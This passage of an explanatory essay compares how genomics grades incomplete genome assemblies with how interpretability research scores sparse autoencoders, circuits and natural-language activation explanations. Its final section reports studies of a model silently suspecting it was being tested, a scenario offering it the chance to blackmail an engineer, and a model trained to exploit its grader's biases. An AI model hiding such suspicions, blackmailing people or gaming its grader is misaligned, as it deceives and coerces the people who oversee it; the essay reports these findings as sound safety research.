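But the consortium had made its list mainly by placing reads on a reference, just as the methods under test do. It left out regions where this gave no reliable answer. Version 4.2.1 of the benchmark excluded both sex chromosomes and 12 percent of the other chromosomes, including some of the regions where people differ most. The score of 0.999 therefore applied only to the easier part of the genome. Suppose variants are evenly spread, and a method finds 99.9 percent of those in the 85 percent of the genome that the benchmark covers and half of those in the rest. It would find about 92 percent overall but still score 99.9 percent on the benchmark. A high score on an AI safety test has the same weakness if the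 testers dropped every case they could not grade.

Leaving those regions out was reasonable, because a benchmark with wrong answers would have been worse. The consortium also published which regions it trusted. But the headline score does not include that information, so a reader could easily take 0.999 to describe a whole genome.

Hansen and colleagues replaced the list of variants with the man's entire genome, in both its maternal and paternal versions, so that a laboratory can compare its results letter by letter. Their benchmark adds 15.3 percent of the genome, which the older one left out, and has its own short list of doubtful regions. They used it to test one of the best methods for finding variants. With GRCh38 as the reference, the method reconstructed about 93 or 94 percent of the man's genome, with one error in every 5,000 to 10,000 bases. With T2T-CHM13, it reconstructed 96 to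 98 percent, but slightly less accurately, since many of the added bases were in difficult regions. An assembly built from the man's own reads, without a reference, covered 99.94 percent of his genome and had about one error in 125,000 bases.

They also counted the errors in an earlier assembly of the same genome. They found 66,544 with the whole-genome benchmark, but only 30,505 of these lay in regions that could be checked with a list of variants. This list was newer and broader than version 4.2.1, which would probably have missed even more errors.

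These results are consistent with the 0.999 score. F1 can't be compared directly with an error rate, because F1 counts only the places where a person differs from the reference, while an error rate counts every base. The old benchmark was also very accurate where it applied. Outside duplicated regions, the two benchmarks disagreed on only 219 variants across the more than 2.5 billion bases that both covered reliably. Nearly all of these were mistakes in the old benchmark.

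### Two decades with an incomplete reference

Geneticists did a great deal with the sequence despite these faults. *Characterization of large-scale genomic differences in the first complete human genome* says the first draft "contributed enormously" to medical genetics and the study of evolution. Its successor, GRCh38, still has hundreds of gaps and errors, but hospitals around the world use it for diagnosis. Doctors check how common a variant is in a database that now covers 807,162 people.

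A complete sequence would have had to wait until the second half of the 2010s, when reads that were both long and accurate first became available. The 2003 claim of near completeness may have made the gaps easier to forget, but it did not cause them.

Aganezov and colleagues also provide some evidence that the old reference was sound at positions known to matter for disease. They searched T2T-CHM13 for the positions of 138,927 variants that geneticists had classed as causing or probably causing disease, and found 99.6 percent of them. But researchers had discovered these variants with the older references, so they had to lie in regions those references contained. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how many harmful variants are still hidden in the gaps.

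About half of patients with a rare disease still have no genetic diagnosis. Folland and colleagues think short reads and incomplete references are probably a major reason. We don't know how many of these patients a complete reference would help, because short reads have trouble with an estimated 10 to 15 percent of the genome. Even long reads have trouble in the newly added regions, where Aganezov and colleagues found that two long-read technologies agreed on only about 40 percent of the single-letter variants.

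In *Implications of the first complete human genome assembly* (2022), Michèle Ramsay, who works on African genomes, expects diminishing returns from sequencing more people's genomes completely, unless researchers choose those people carefully and include diverse ancestries.

Evidence from outside the T2T Consortium supports the switch to its sequence. Schmitz, Ameur and Johansson (2025), in *T2T-CHM13 improves read mapping and detection of clinically relevant genetic variation*, reanalysed the genomes of 1,000 Swedes and found that the reads matched the complete reference better than the older one, GRCh38, and covered the genes more evenly. The share of reads that could belong in more than one place went up, because GRCh38 had merged stretches that are separate. The program had given those reads' positions high confidence scores on GRCh38 only because there was one place to put them. Laboratories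 have still been slow to switch. *FixItFelix* notes that GRCh38 has many resources and annotations that T2T-CHM13 lacks.

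## How does genomics now grade an incomplete sequence?

Users of GRCh38 could not tell from the sequence alone which stretches were wrongly merged or duplicated. Geneticists have tried four ways of warning them: notes on problem regions, named grades for whole genomes, minimum scores, and lists of regions that a project's members consider unreliable.

### Notes on problem regions

In September 2001 the laboratories of the Human Genome Project agreed on a statement to attach to every finished sequence. The laboratory declared that, unless it had noted otherwise, it had good data for every region, had tried to resolve every problem, and had confirmed the assembly by cutting the DNA with enzymes and checking the lengths of the pieces. Readers could therefore infer that a region without a note met the standard, if the laboratory had followed the rules.

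Where a region fell short, the laboratory chose a tag from a common list that NHGRI published. For example, it marked a doubtful base as "unsure" and gave its best guess. The tag "unresolved tandem repeat" meant that a unit of DNA occurred many times in a row but nobody could determine how many. Before using this tag, the laboratory had to connect both ends of the repeat to unique sequence, measure the length of the region by a separate method, and check any leftover pieces for DNA that didn't belong to the repeat. It then joined the two sides and estimated how many bases were missing.

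Suppose a repeat unit is 50 bases long, the measured region is 6,000, and the published sequence contains 4,000 of those. The missing 2,000 bases are then about 40 more copies of a unit the user can already see. In an ordinary gap, they could be anything, including part of a gene. NHGRI's rules therefore distinguished the two cases, and NHGRI advised against filling an unresolved repeat with Ns (unknown bases) because these "can imply a lower quality of sequence than actually exists".

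GRCh38 has a simpler system. *Closing Human Reference Genome Gaps* counts 783 gaps in it and sorts them into types such as "telomere", "short_arm" and "heterochromatin" (the repetitive DNA outside the euchromatin). These labels show where a gap is, but only roughly what it might contain. Tags of either kind can also mark only the problems somebody has noticed, and nobody had noticed most of the errors in medically important genes that the T2T sequence later corrected.

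### Six grades

By 2009 cheap sequencing machines had filled the public databases with drafts of very uneven quality. Chain, Grafham and colleagues (2009), in *Genome Project Standards in a New Era of Sequencing*, complained that users could judge a draft only by searching the databases for its reads, which were not always there, or by counting its contigs. According to the Sanger Institute's *Standards for a new genomic age* (2009), many laboratories had wanted only short stretches of sequence to compare with a related species, not a proper draft.

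Chain and colleagues, from more than ten sequencing centres, proposed six grades to replace "draft" and "finished". *Use of Low-Coverage, Large-Insert, Short-Read Data* (O'Brien, Gong and colleagues, 2011) describes four of them in full. The Sequence Ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing DNA sequences, defines the other two. ZFIN lists one as *annotation_directed_improved_draft*, and Virtual Fly Brain lists the other as *noncontiguous_finished*.

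| Grade | What it requires | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard draft | Reads assembled into contigs, the minimum for a public database | Missing sequence, poor regions, DNA from other species |
| High-quality draft | At least 90 percent of the genome or target, and an effort to remove other species' DNA | Wrong letters, wrong joins, contigs in no particular order |
| Improved high-quality draft | Further work to close gaps, and no wrong joins that anyone can detect | Wrong joins that nobody has detected, especially in repeats |
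| Annotation-directed improvement | Annotated and verified coding regions | Problems outside the coding regions |
| Noncontiguous finished | Successful work on most gaps, wrong joins and poor regions | The few that resisted |
| Finished | Fewer than one error in 100,000 bases, and each chromosome in one piece | Rare exceptions, noted in the record |

To count as "finished", a sequence could now have only a tenth as many wrong letters as the Bermuda standard had allowed. According to Scientific American's *Geneticists call for better draft sequences*, only the genomes of bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) met this standard in 2009, and the human genome counted as "noncontiguous finished". The sequence that NHGRI had declared finished in 2003 therefore dropped a grade, even though curators had, if anything, improved it since.

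Chain and colleagues avoided rigid numerical thresholds because the technology was changing quickly. That helped the grades stay useful but made some of them hard to apply. For example, one requirement is that a sequence has no detectable wrong joins. Whether a sequence meets it depends on how hard someone has looked, so a careless laboratory can meet it more easily than a careful one. O'Brien and colleagues thought this requirement was nearly impossible to meet or check for an organism without a close relative to compare it with.

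They also objected that the 90 percent minimum for a high-quality draft was low, and that neither that grade nor the next set a minimum for genes, which most researchers care about. They proposed another label, "enhanced-quality draft", for a genome with more than 95 percent of its coding sequences. To show that this could be done cheaply, they resequenced a plant-infecting bacterium and checked the results against its finished genome. One of their assemblies had 97 percent of the single-copy genes complete but was 258,000 bases too short, about 4 percent of the genome. Most of the shortfall came from repeats that the assembly program had merged.

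### Did anyone use the grades?

Some papers adopted these grades. *The Peach v2.0 release* (2017) reasonably classes the peach genome as both an improved high-quality draft and an annotation-directed improvement. This suggests that the grades did not form a single scale, since work on the genes and work on the gaps can proceed separately. Other papers kept using two labels. *ImproveAssembly* (2018) still divides genomes into "complete" and "draft", nine years after Chain and colleagues tried to replace that division.

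The largest American sequence database, run by the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), has its own four levels: contig, scaffold, chromosome and complete. A scaffold is a set of contigs in a known order, usually with gaps between them. The levels describe how far the pieces have been joined up, not whether the letters or the joins are right. A sequence at the "chromosome" level may have no gaps or many. In the mid-2010s the bioinformatician Keith Bradnam went through the database for *Tales of drafty genomes*, on his blog ACGT. He found that NCBI listed only 24 of its 2,032 genomes from eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) as complete, about 1 percent.

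The laboratory that produced a sequence normally assigns its label, and other researchers often discover mistakes only when they try to use the data. *Genome-scale metabolic reconstructions of multiple Salmonella strains reveal serovar-specific metabolic traits* began with 439 genomes that public databases listed as complete or as whole chromosomes. After testing them, the researchers discarded 29, each with more than 70 runs of 30 unknown bases. These runs had broken up genes and created false ones.

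*In silico Comparison of 19 Porphyromonas gingivalis Strains*, a study of a bacterium that lives in the mouth, describes one strain whose record consisted of 284 contigs but looked like a single circular chromosome. The laboratory had put the contigs in the order of a related strain's genome and joined them with strings of 100 Ns. If the two strains differ in the order of their DNA, the difference would not show in the record.

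NCBI automatically predicts the proteins in a submitted bacterial genome, estimates how complete the set is, and flags the genome if the estimate is far below the species average, according to its *Genome Notes*. It also flags genomes with unusually few genes. These checks can catch an unusually bad genome, but not a region missing from every sequenced genome of the species, because the average would lack it too. An AI company that writes its own system card is also grading its own work, and outsiders need the underlying data to check that work any better than NCBI checks genomes.

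### Minimum scores

The Earth BioGenome Project, which hopes to sequence all eukaryotic species, grades sequences with numbers instead of names. Its basic standard, in its *Report on Assembly Standards* (2026), is "6.C.Q40".

The 6 means that the contigs must have an N50 of at least 10⁶, or one million, bases, so at least half of the assembled bases lie in contigs of that length or longer. If an assembly has contigs of 5, 3, 1 and 1 million bases, the largest holds half of the 10 million, so the N50 is 5 million. The C means that the scaffolds are as long as chromosomes, again measured by N50. Q40 means at most one error in 10,000 bases.

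The same code describes the project's other standards:

| Code | Used for | Contigs (N50) | Scaffolds (N50) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.C.Q40 | Species with plenty of DNA | 1 million bases | Whole chromosomes | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5.C.Q40 | Individuals with 10 to 100 billionths of a gram of DNA | 100,000 bases | Whole chromosomes | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5.6.Q40 | Individuals with less than one billionth of a gram | 100,000 bases | 1 million bases | 1 in 10,000 |
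| C.C.Q60 | Telomere-to-telomere assemblies | Whole chromosomes | Whole chromosomes | 1 in a million |

A tiny animal may not contain enough DNA for the best methods, so the project sets a lower standard for it. NHGRI made a similar allowance in 2003 but still used the word "finished". The project gives its lower standard a different code, so readers who see a 5 instead of the usual 6 know that the contigs may be shorter.

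A program can increase an assembly's N50 by joining pieces that don't belong together, so the project sets further requirements. Less than 5 percent of the assembly may be false duplication. More than 90 percent of it must be assigned to a chromosome, and more than 90 percent of the organism's own RNA transcripts must match it. More than 90 percent of a standard set of genes must be present, complete and in a single copy. Laboratories must also publish their raw reads, which lets others reassemble the genome. The project still accepts genomes that miss these targets, but intends to return to them.

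Another requirement uses k-mers, which are short strings of *k* letters. A laboratory lists the k-mers of a chosen length, such as 31 letters, that occur reliably in its reads, and more than 90 percent of them must also occur in the assembly. This measures missing sequence without a reference genome.

Programs can use the same strings to estimate the accuracy of the letters. A string in the assembly that occurs in none of the reads probably contains an error. If *p* is the chance that a base is wrong, and errors are independent, all *k* bases of a string are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. So if a share *f* of the assembly's strings are missing from the reads,

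1 − *f* = (1 − *p*)^*k*

and *p* is roughly *f*/*k* when *f* is small. With strings of 31 letters, one suspicious string in 10,000 would mean about one wrong base in 310,000, or Q55.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on the quality of the reads. Hansen and colleagues tested it on five older assemblies of HG002, a man's genome that laboratories use as a benchmark. For three assemblies made with one company's long reads, it overstated quality by 7.9 to 11.7 points, so the true error rate was 6 to 15 times the estimated rate. Reads from the same technology were used both to build and to check these assemblies, and the method also did not penalise missing or merged sequence. The Earth BioGenome Project advises that laboratories should "ideally" check an assembly against separate reads.

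A Q score reported without its method is less precise than it looks, because even the length of the strings changes the score. Hansen and colleagues' own assembly of HG002 scored Q68.9 with strings of 31 letters and Q76.2 with strings of 21, a fivefold difference in the estimated error rate of the same sequence.

### Looking for genes that ought to be there

The usual test for missing genes is BUSCO, short for Benchmarking Universal Single-Copy Orthologs. Orthologs are versions of a gene that different species have inherited from a common ancestor. BUSCO searches an assembly for genes that nearly every species in a group has exactly once, and counts how many are complete, fragmented, missing or duplicated. If 95 percent of them are present, the assembly probably contains about 95 percent of the species' similar genes, including those nobody has looked for.

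The set for the threespine stickleback, a fish, had 3,640 genes. *Improved contiguity of the threespine stickleback genome using long-read sequencing* closed 10,394 of the 13,538 gaps in the old assembly, then used the set to check whether the new sequence had added coding regions.

BUSCO is a poor guide to the rest of the genome because the genes it looks for are unusually easy to assemble. Each normally occurs only once, and few lie in long repeats. A search for such genes would barely have detected the absence of the 8 percent of the human genome that the T2T Consortium added in 2022, because that portion held only half a percent of the protein-coding genes. Similarly, in O'Brien and colleagues' bacterium, nearly all the single-copy genes were found even though 4 percent of the DNA was missing.

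A low BUSCO score can also mislead. The Earth BioGenome Project relaxes its 90 percent minimum for species only distantly related to those behind the gene set, since they may really lack some of the "universal" genes. BUSCO therefore works best for organisms whose relatives geneticists already know well. The project also makes an exception for species with extra sets of chromosomes, because their true second copies of genes look like assembly errors.

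### A list of doubtful regions

Hansen and colleagues went beyond an overall score for the HG002 genome assembly and published the location of every region they had reason to doubt. The assembly contains both the maternal and paternal chromosomes, about 6 billion bases. Their 2025 preprint, published in *Cell* in 2026, lists 3,172 low-confidence regions totaling 38.8 million bases, or 0.65 percent of the assembly.

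Long rows of near-identical ribosomal RNA genes, called rDNA arrays, account for 86.3 percent of those doubtful bases. Hansen and colleagues listed all the large arrays without trying to separate the good parts from the bad. The other 5.3 million bases failed at least one test. In 237 regions, which contain 4.9 million bases, too many reads from two technologies disagreed with the assembly. Another test looked for places where the sequence seemed to jump from the mother's version to the father's. Members of the public reported 20 of the regions through the project's website.

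A laboratory that uses HG002 to test its methods can leave out these doubtful regions, so that it doesn't count a mistake in the benchmark as its own. Knowing where the regions are is more useful than knowing only that they make up 0.65 percent of the genome. The number of regions means little by itself, because one program flagged 1,893 regions totaling fewer than half a million bases, while nine gaps contain 31.1 million.

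The list of errors is not exhaustive. Hansen and colleagues examined a random 20 of the 219 places where the new assembly disagrees with the older benchmark of variants. They found two errors in the assembly, plus one place where the man's cells may differ from one another. At that rate, the list would have missed around 20 errors in more than 2.5 billion bases. This is an excellent result, but the sample is small and the comparison can't reveal mistakes that both sources share. It also omits the most repetitive DNA, which the older benchmark doesn't cover.

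### Versions and dates

All of these labels change meaning over time. The Earth BioGenome Project has revised its standard six times since July 2019, and the current version, 7.0, dates from January 2026. Some revisions did not make the standard harder to meet. In May 2023 the project proposed the lower minimum for species with little DNA, as new methods made it possible to sequence them. A reader needs to know the version to understand what "meets the standard" means for a given genome.

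The sequence also changes between releases. The T2T Consortium made 38,037 small corrections to its HG002 assembly and replaced 210 larger sections between version 0.7 (November 2022) and version 1.1 (July 2024). It had counted two copies of the ribosomal unit on one chromosome, but newer reads showed six. Each release has a number, a date and a record of the corrections, so a laboratory that tested its methods on an early version can find out which of its apparent errors were caused by mistakes in the benchmark.

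### Is HG002 complete?

Hansen and colleagues and *The Q100 preprint!* (2025), the announcement from the Genome Informatics group that led the work, both call the HG002 genome "complete", although nine of its ten large rDNA arrays still have a gap in the middle. The T2T Consortium was more careful in September 2020, when its first human genome lacked only five such arrays and it titled its announcement *The (near) complete sequence of a human genome*. In 2022 it dropped the "(near)" and used the title *The complete sequence of a human genome* for a sequence that had no gaps but lacked a Y chromosome.

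The consortium mentions the gaps in HG002 on its project page and calls the assembly "otherwise T2T". The Earth BioGenome Project would not accept that description, because it defines a telomere-to-telomere (T2T) assembly as one with no gaps. Others use the term for any assembly that reaches both ends of every chromosome, even if gaps remain in between.

How much this matters depends, as it did in 2003, on what one counts. The nine gaps make up about half a percent of the genome, but the assembly has in place only 49 of HG002's estimated 600 or more copies of the ribosomal unit, about 8 percent. The assembly is close enough to complete for studying almost any other gene, but it is barely a draft for studying the ribosomal genes.

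Bradnam had complained about this kind of usage for years. He quoted a dictionary that defines "complete" as "not lacking anything" and thought very few genomes qualified. He worried mainly that researchers would download a genome that everyone believed was finished and fail to find what they needed. He also noticed that from 2013 more papers had "draft genome sequence" in their titles than "complete genome sequence". This was more honest, but to him it felt as if geneticists were giving up on finishing genomes.

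In August 2026, after the HG002 paper and several related ones came out in *Cell*, Keith Bradnam changed his verdict, writing in ACGT's *Finally* that "Complete genome sequences are here". He no longer works in genomics, according to *Who is Keith Bradnam?*, so he had no obvious stake in the announcement. These genomes are far more complete than the ones he had criticised, but he didn't mention the ribosomal genes, and HG002 is still incomplete by his dictionary's definition. That month, the trade magazine The Pathologist used "complete genome" in a headline and "nearly complete" in the article. "Complete except for the ribosomal DNA" would have been accurate in both places.

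## How is the explained share of a neural network measured?

Geneticists can estimate that gaps make up about half a percent of the HG002 genome because they know roughly how long a human genome is. Nobody knows how many features a neural network has, so researchers measure how well the features they have found reproduce the network's activity and report the result as a percentage.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

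A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of them, and this list is the activation *x*. A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder converts *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild *x*. Each feature has a fixed direction *d*, itself a list of numbers as long as *x*, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

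x̂ = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant. Training adjusts both halves to make the following sum as small as possible on average:

‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the real activation and the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using features (in the simple case where every direction has length one), and λ sets the balance between them. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild each activation from thousands of features at once, a mixture nobody could make sense of. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this method at Anthropic in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a simpler rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero.

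The most common score is the variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖*x* − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. An autoencoder that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that rebuilds every activation exactly scores 1.

Explained variance is a share of squared distance, not of the network's concepts or computation. An autoencoder can get a perfect score without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could explain 100 percent of the variance by giving every possible activation its own feature. Only one feature would be active per token, and the features would have no structure.

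### Loss recovered

Variance explained also treats every part of the activation as equally important, though the network may rely heavily on some parts and hardly at all on others. So researchers run the network with the reconstruction in place of the real activation at one layer and see how much worse it predicts the next token. They measure this by how much the loss rises. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next.

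To turn the loss into a percentage, they need a worst case, and the usual choice is to replace the activation with zeros:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose a network normally has a loss of 2.00, which rises to 12.00 with zeros and to 2.18 with the reconstruction. The loss recovered is (12.00 − 2.18) / (12.00 − 2.00), or 98.2 percent. Suppose also that in this family of networks, cutting the training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) by a factor of ten raises the loss by 9 percent. A network trained with a tenth of the compute would then also have a loss of 2.18, so the reconstruction raises the loss as much as a tenfold cut in training compute would.

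| What the later layers receive | Loss | Loss recovered | Compute to train an equally good network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Good reconstruction | 2.18 | 98.2% | 10% |
| Poor reconstruction | 3.00 | 90% | About 0.002% |
| Zeros | 12.00 | 0% | – |

The losses are invented, but the two scores in the second row are real. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They reported the 10 percent in the main text and put the 98.2 percent in a footnote, because zeros damage the network so much that even a very poor reconstruction gets a high score. In the third row, a reconstruction that recovers 90 percent of the loss would leave a network that performs only as well as one trained with a fifty-thousandth of the compute.

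Gao and colleagues replaced the activity at a single layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network, and every other layer ran as normal. The 10 percent therefore doesn't mean that the autoencoder captured a tenth of GPT-4. But restating the result as a share of compute makes it much easier to interpret, since people have some idea of how a model with a tenth of the compute compares with the original.

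Neither score tests whether a feature's description is correct. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automatic test gave the description "stop" a high mark, because the test mostly checked recall and hardly penalised the description for covering every other use of the word. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific.

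### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Each autoencoder explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the layer's activations, using fewer than 300 features for the average token.

Over a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2 percent of the features in the smallest autoencoder were never active, compared with 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. Only about 12 million of the largest autoencoder's 34 million features were therefore active. Gao and colleagues used a different training method and reduced the inactive share to 7 percent in their largest autoencoder.

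To look for missing features, Templeton and colleagues chose families of concepts that the model clearly knew. They gave the model a phrase naming one concept, took the five most active features, had Claude describe each one, and asked a person whether any description specifically matched the concept. The model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. Like BUSCO, this is a test for things that should be present, but nobody has shown that London boroughs are typical of what the model knows, so the 60 percent applies only to them.

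Templeton and colleagues also tested which concepts an autoencoder was likely to miss, using between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. An autoencoder was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency in the text passed a threshold. That threshold was slightly below one in *N*, where *N* is the number of working features. With 12 million working features, it was a little under one mention in roughly 12 million words. For a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens, researchers would probably need about a billion working features. Like the gaps in the draft genome, these gaps are not random. They are more likely for rare concepts, so an autoencoder is weakest when someone is looking for a rare and dangerous piece of knowledge.

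The reconstruction can retain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The boroughs check can therefore underestimate what the autoencoder captures, though a researcher looking for a New York City feature would still not find one.

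The researchers had no estimate of the total number of features, but thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short", even for the one layer they studied. The autoencoders could still explain 65 percent of the variance because a few common features can account for most of it. Finding all the features in every layer with the same methods would have taken more compute than training the model. The researchers also trained the autoencoders on ordinary text that included no conversations with Claude.

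### The unexplained remainder

If the unexplained part of the activity consisted only of features that nobody had found yet, larger autoencoders would eventually find them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each activation they calculated the error, *x* − x̂, and they fitted the best linear formula for predicting the error from *x*. The formula typically captured about half of the error, with a range of 15 to 72 percent across autoencoders.

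The predictable part of the error shrank as the autoencoders grew, and Engels and colleagues think it contains the features still to be found. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size while the number of features grew by several orders of magnitude, as long as the number active at once was fixed. In other layers it shrank slightly. They also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error from one autoencoder. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, against 54 percent for the one trained on the predictable part, and its features were harder to interpret. Leaving out the unpredictable part damaged the network's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

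The differences between the two halves are small, and the constant remainder is an extrapolation from the autoencoders that existed in 2024. But the remainder is a reason to doubt that researchers can reach 100 percent with larger autoencoders of the same kind, much as geneticists could not resolve long repeats by collecting more short reads. Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

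In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) included the unexplained remainder in their diagrams. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, through a "replacement model" in which 30 million features replace the neurons. They drew attribution graphs, each for a single prompt, in which the nodes are active features and the arrows show how strongly one feature affects another. For example, they asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California features instead, it answered "Sacramento".

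The replacement model never matches the real one exactly, so Lindsey and colleagues added error nodes, which hold the difference between the two. Nobody can interpret an error node, but it shows where in the calculation something is missing and how much the missing part contributes. Similarly, a string of Ns in a genome sequence can show the position and length of a stretch that hasn't been read.

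Error nodes leave out some of what the graph fails to explain. A language model's attention layers move information from one token to another. The replacement model copies the pattern of attention from the real model, so the graph cannot explain why information came from one token rather than another. A reader who judged the graph only by its error nodes would therefore overestimate how complete it was.

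Lindsey and colleagues also estimated that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. All their published examples come from these successful cases, and they add that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is rough, since they chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying. It is still a better guide than the variance explained to whether the method would work on a new prompt.

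### Scoring a circuit

Researchers who study a circuit try to explain how a network does one task, not everything it does. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) did this for GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads (the units that make up its attention layers). The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups and judged it by three tests.

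Let *F* measure how well a set of parts does the task, for example by how strongly their output favours "Mary" over "John". Let *M* be the whole network and *C* the circuit.

- The circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the network, so that *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*).
- It is complete if the two still match after the researchers remove the same parts from both, whichever parts of the circuit they choose.
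- It is minimal if every part is needed, meaning that for each part there is some situation (perhaps after removing other parts) in which taking it away makes a large difference.

Suppose two attention heads do the same job and a circuit includes only one of them. The circuit is faithful because one head is enough. But if researchers remove that head from both the circuit and the network, the circuit fails while the network still works using the other head. The circuit is therefore incomplete, even if its faithfulness score is 100 percent.

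Completeness is the closest of the three to coverage, but also the hardest to establish. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets of heads to remove, so researchers normally try only some of them. Wang and colleagues concluded that their tests support the explanation but also "point to remaining gaps in our understanding".

The results of all three tests depend on how a part is removed. A researcher might set its output to zero, replace it with its average output, or use its output from a different sentence. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that seemingly insignificant choices like these can change the scores a great deal. One reason is that the removal method changes the task. If the replacement outputs come from a sentence with the same structure but different names, the removed parts still supply information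 about the structure, and the circuit only has to determine the name. If the outputs are set to zero, the circuit has to determine the structure as well. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without the removal method, just as a genome's Q score is hard to interpret without the length of the strings used to calculate it.

The score also depends on the sentences used in the test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits for the same task in GPT-2, each keeping 5 percent of the network's connections. A perfect match would score 1. One circuit, found using sentences with added filler, scored 0.18 on sentences of that kind, 0.33 on ordinary sentences with two people, and −0.18 on sentences with three. The circuit was a poor match on all three kinds, but a single score would not have shown how much its performance varied.

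Even an excellent score does not show that the explanation is the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one passed the usual tests. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the network's internal activity.

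This complicates any claim about coverage. Two groups could each report that they had explained 95 percent of a network's behaviour on a task while describing different mechanisms, and readers couldn't tell this from the percentages. The problem may be less severe in practice, because these networks were tiny. Fewer explanations might fit a larger network that does many things at once, although there would also be far more candidates. If two explanations always predict the same behaviour, it may not matter which one a safety team uses, but it would matter if they gave different predictions for an input that nobody had tested.

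### Translating activity into text

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool that describes activations in English instead of breaking them into features (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The tool starts as two copies of the model being studied. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the score is again the variance explained. It reached between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

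Anthropic says it relies on reconstruction because nobody can directly check a description of an activation without knowing what the activation encodes, and nobody knows that. But a description can lead to a good reconstruction without being true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues solved this by first training both copies on sensible summaries. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can pick out an activation without explaining it, much as a passport number identifies a person without describing them.

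The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. For example, one named a specific Korean historical source that the text never mentioned, although the text was about Korean historical records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that in three open models, an index of false claims rose with the variance explained, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Two quantities that both rise during training will often correlate, so these results don't prove that better reconstruction causes more false claims, but they do show that a higher score doesn't guarantee a more truthful description.

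The tool has still been useful. In ten of 16 safety and capability tests, its descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in more than 5 percent of runs, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote this suspicion down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also asked an AI agent to work out why another model misbehaved. Other researchers had earlier trained that model to exploit the supposed biases of the system that graded it. With the text descriptions, the agent could find the cause even without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help, because it had features for particular biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting the grader.

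For any activation, researchers can calculate the distance between the original and the tool's reconstruction, so they know how much the description misses. They can't tell from the description what is missing, because it is continuous English text with no equivalent of an error node.

Researchers can learn more when they already know what the tool should find. In a test where Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The tool detected this suspicion less often than reading the model's output did, partly because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had described only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. But even tokens right next to the written suspicion had descriptions that did not mention it.

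The sampling problem is hard to avoid because each description takes about 500 tokens to write. Describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and transcripts in real audits are often longer than that. The tool also reads one layer at a time. In the experiment with the misbehaving model, descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned the grading system, but those from two-thirds of the way through did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into it.

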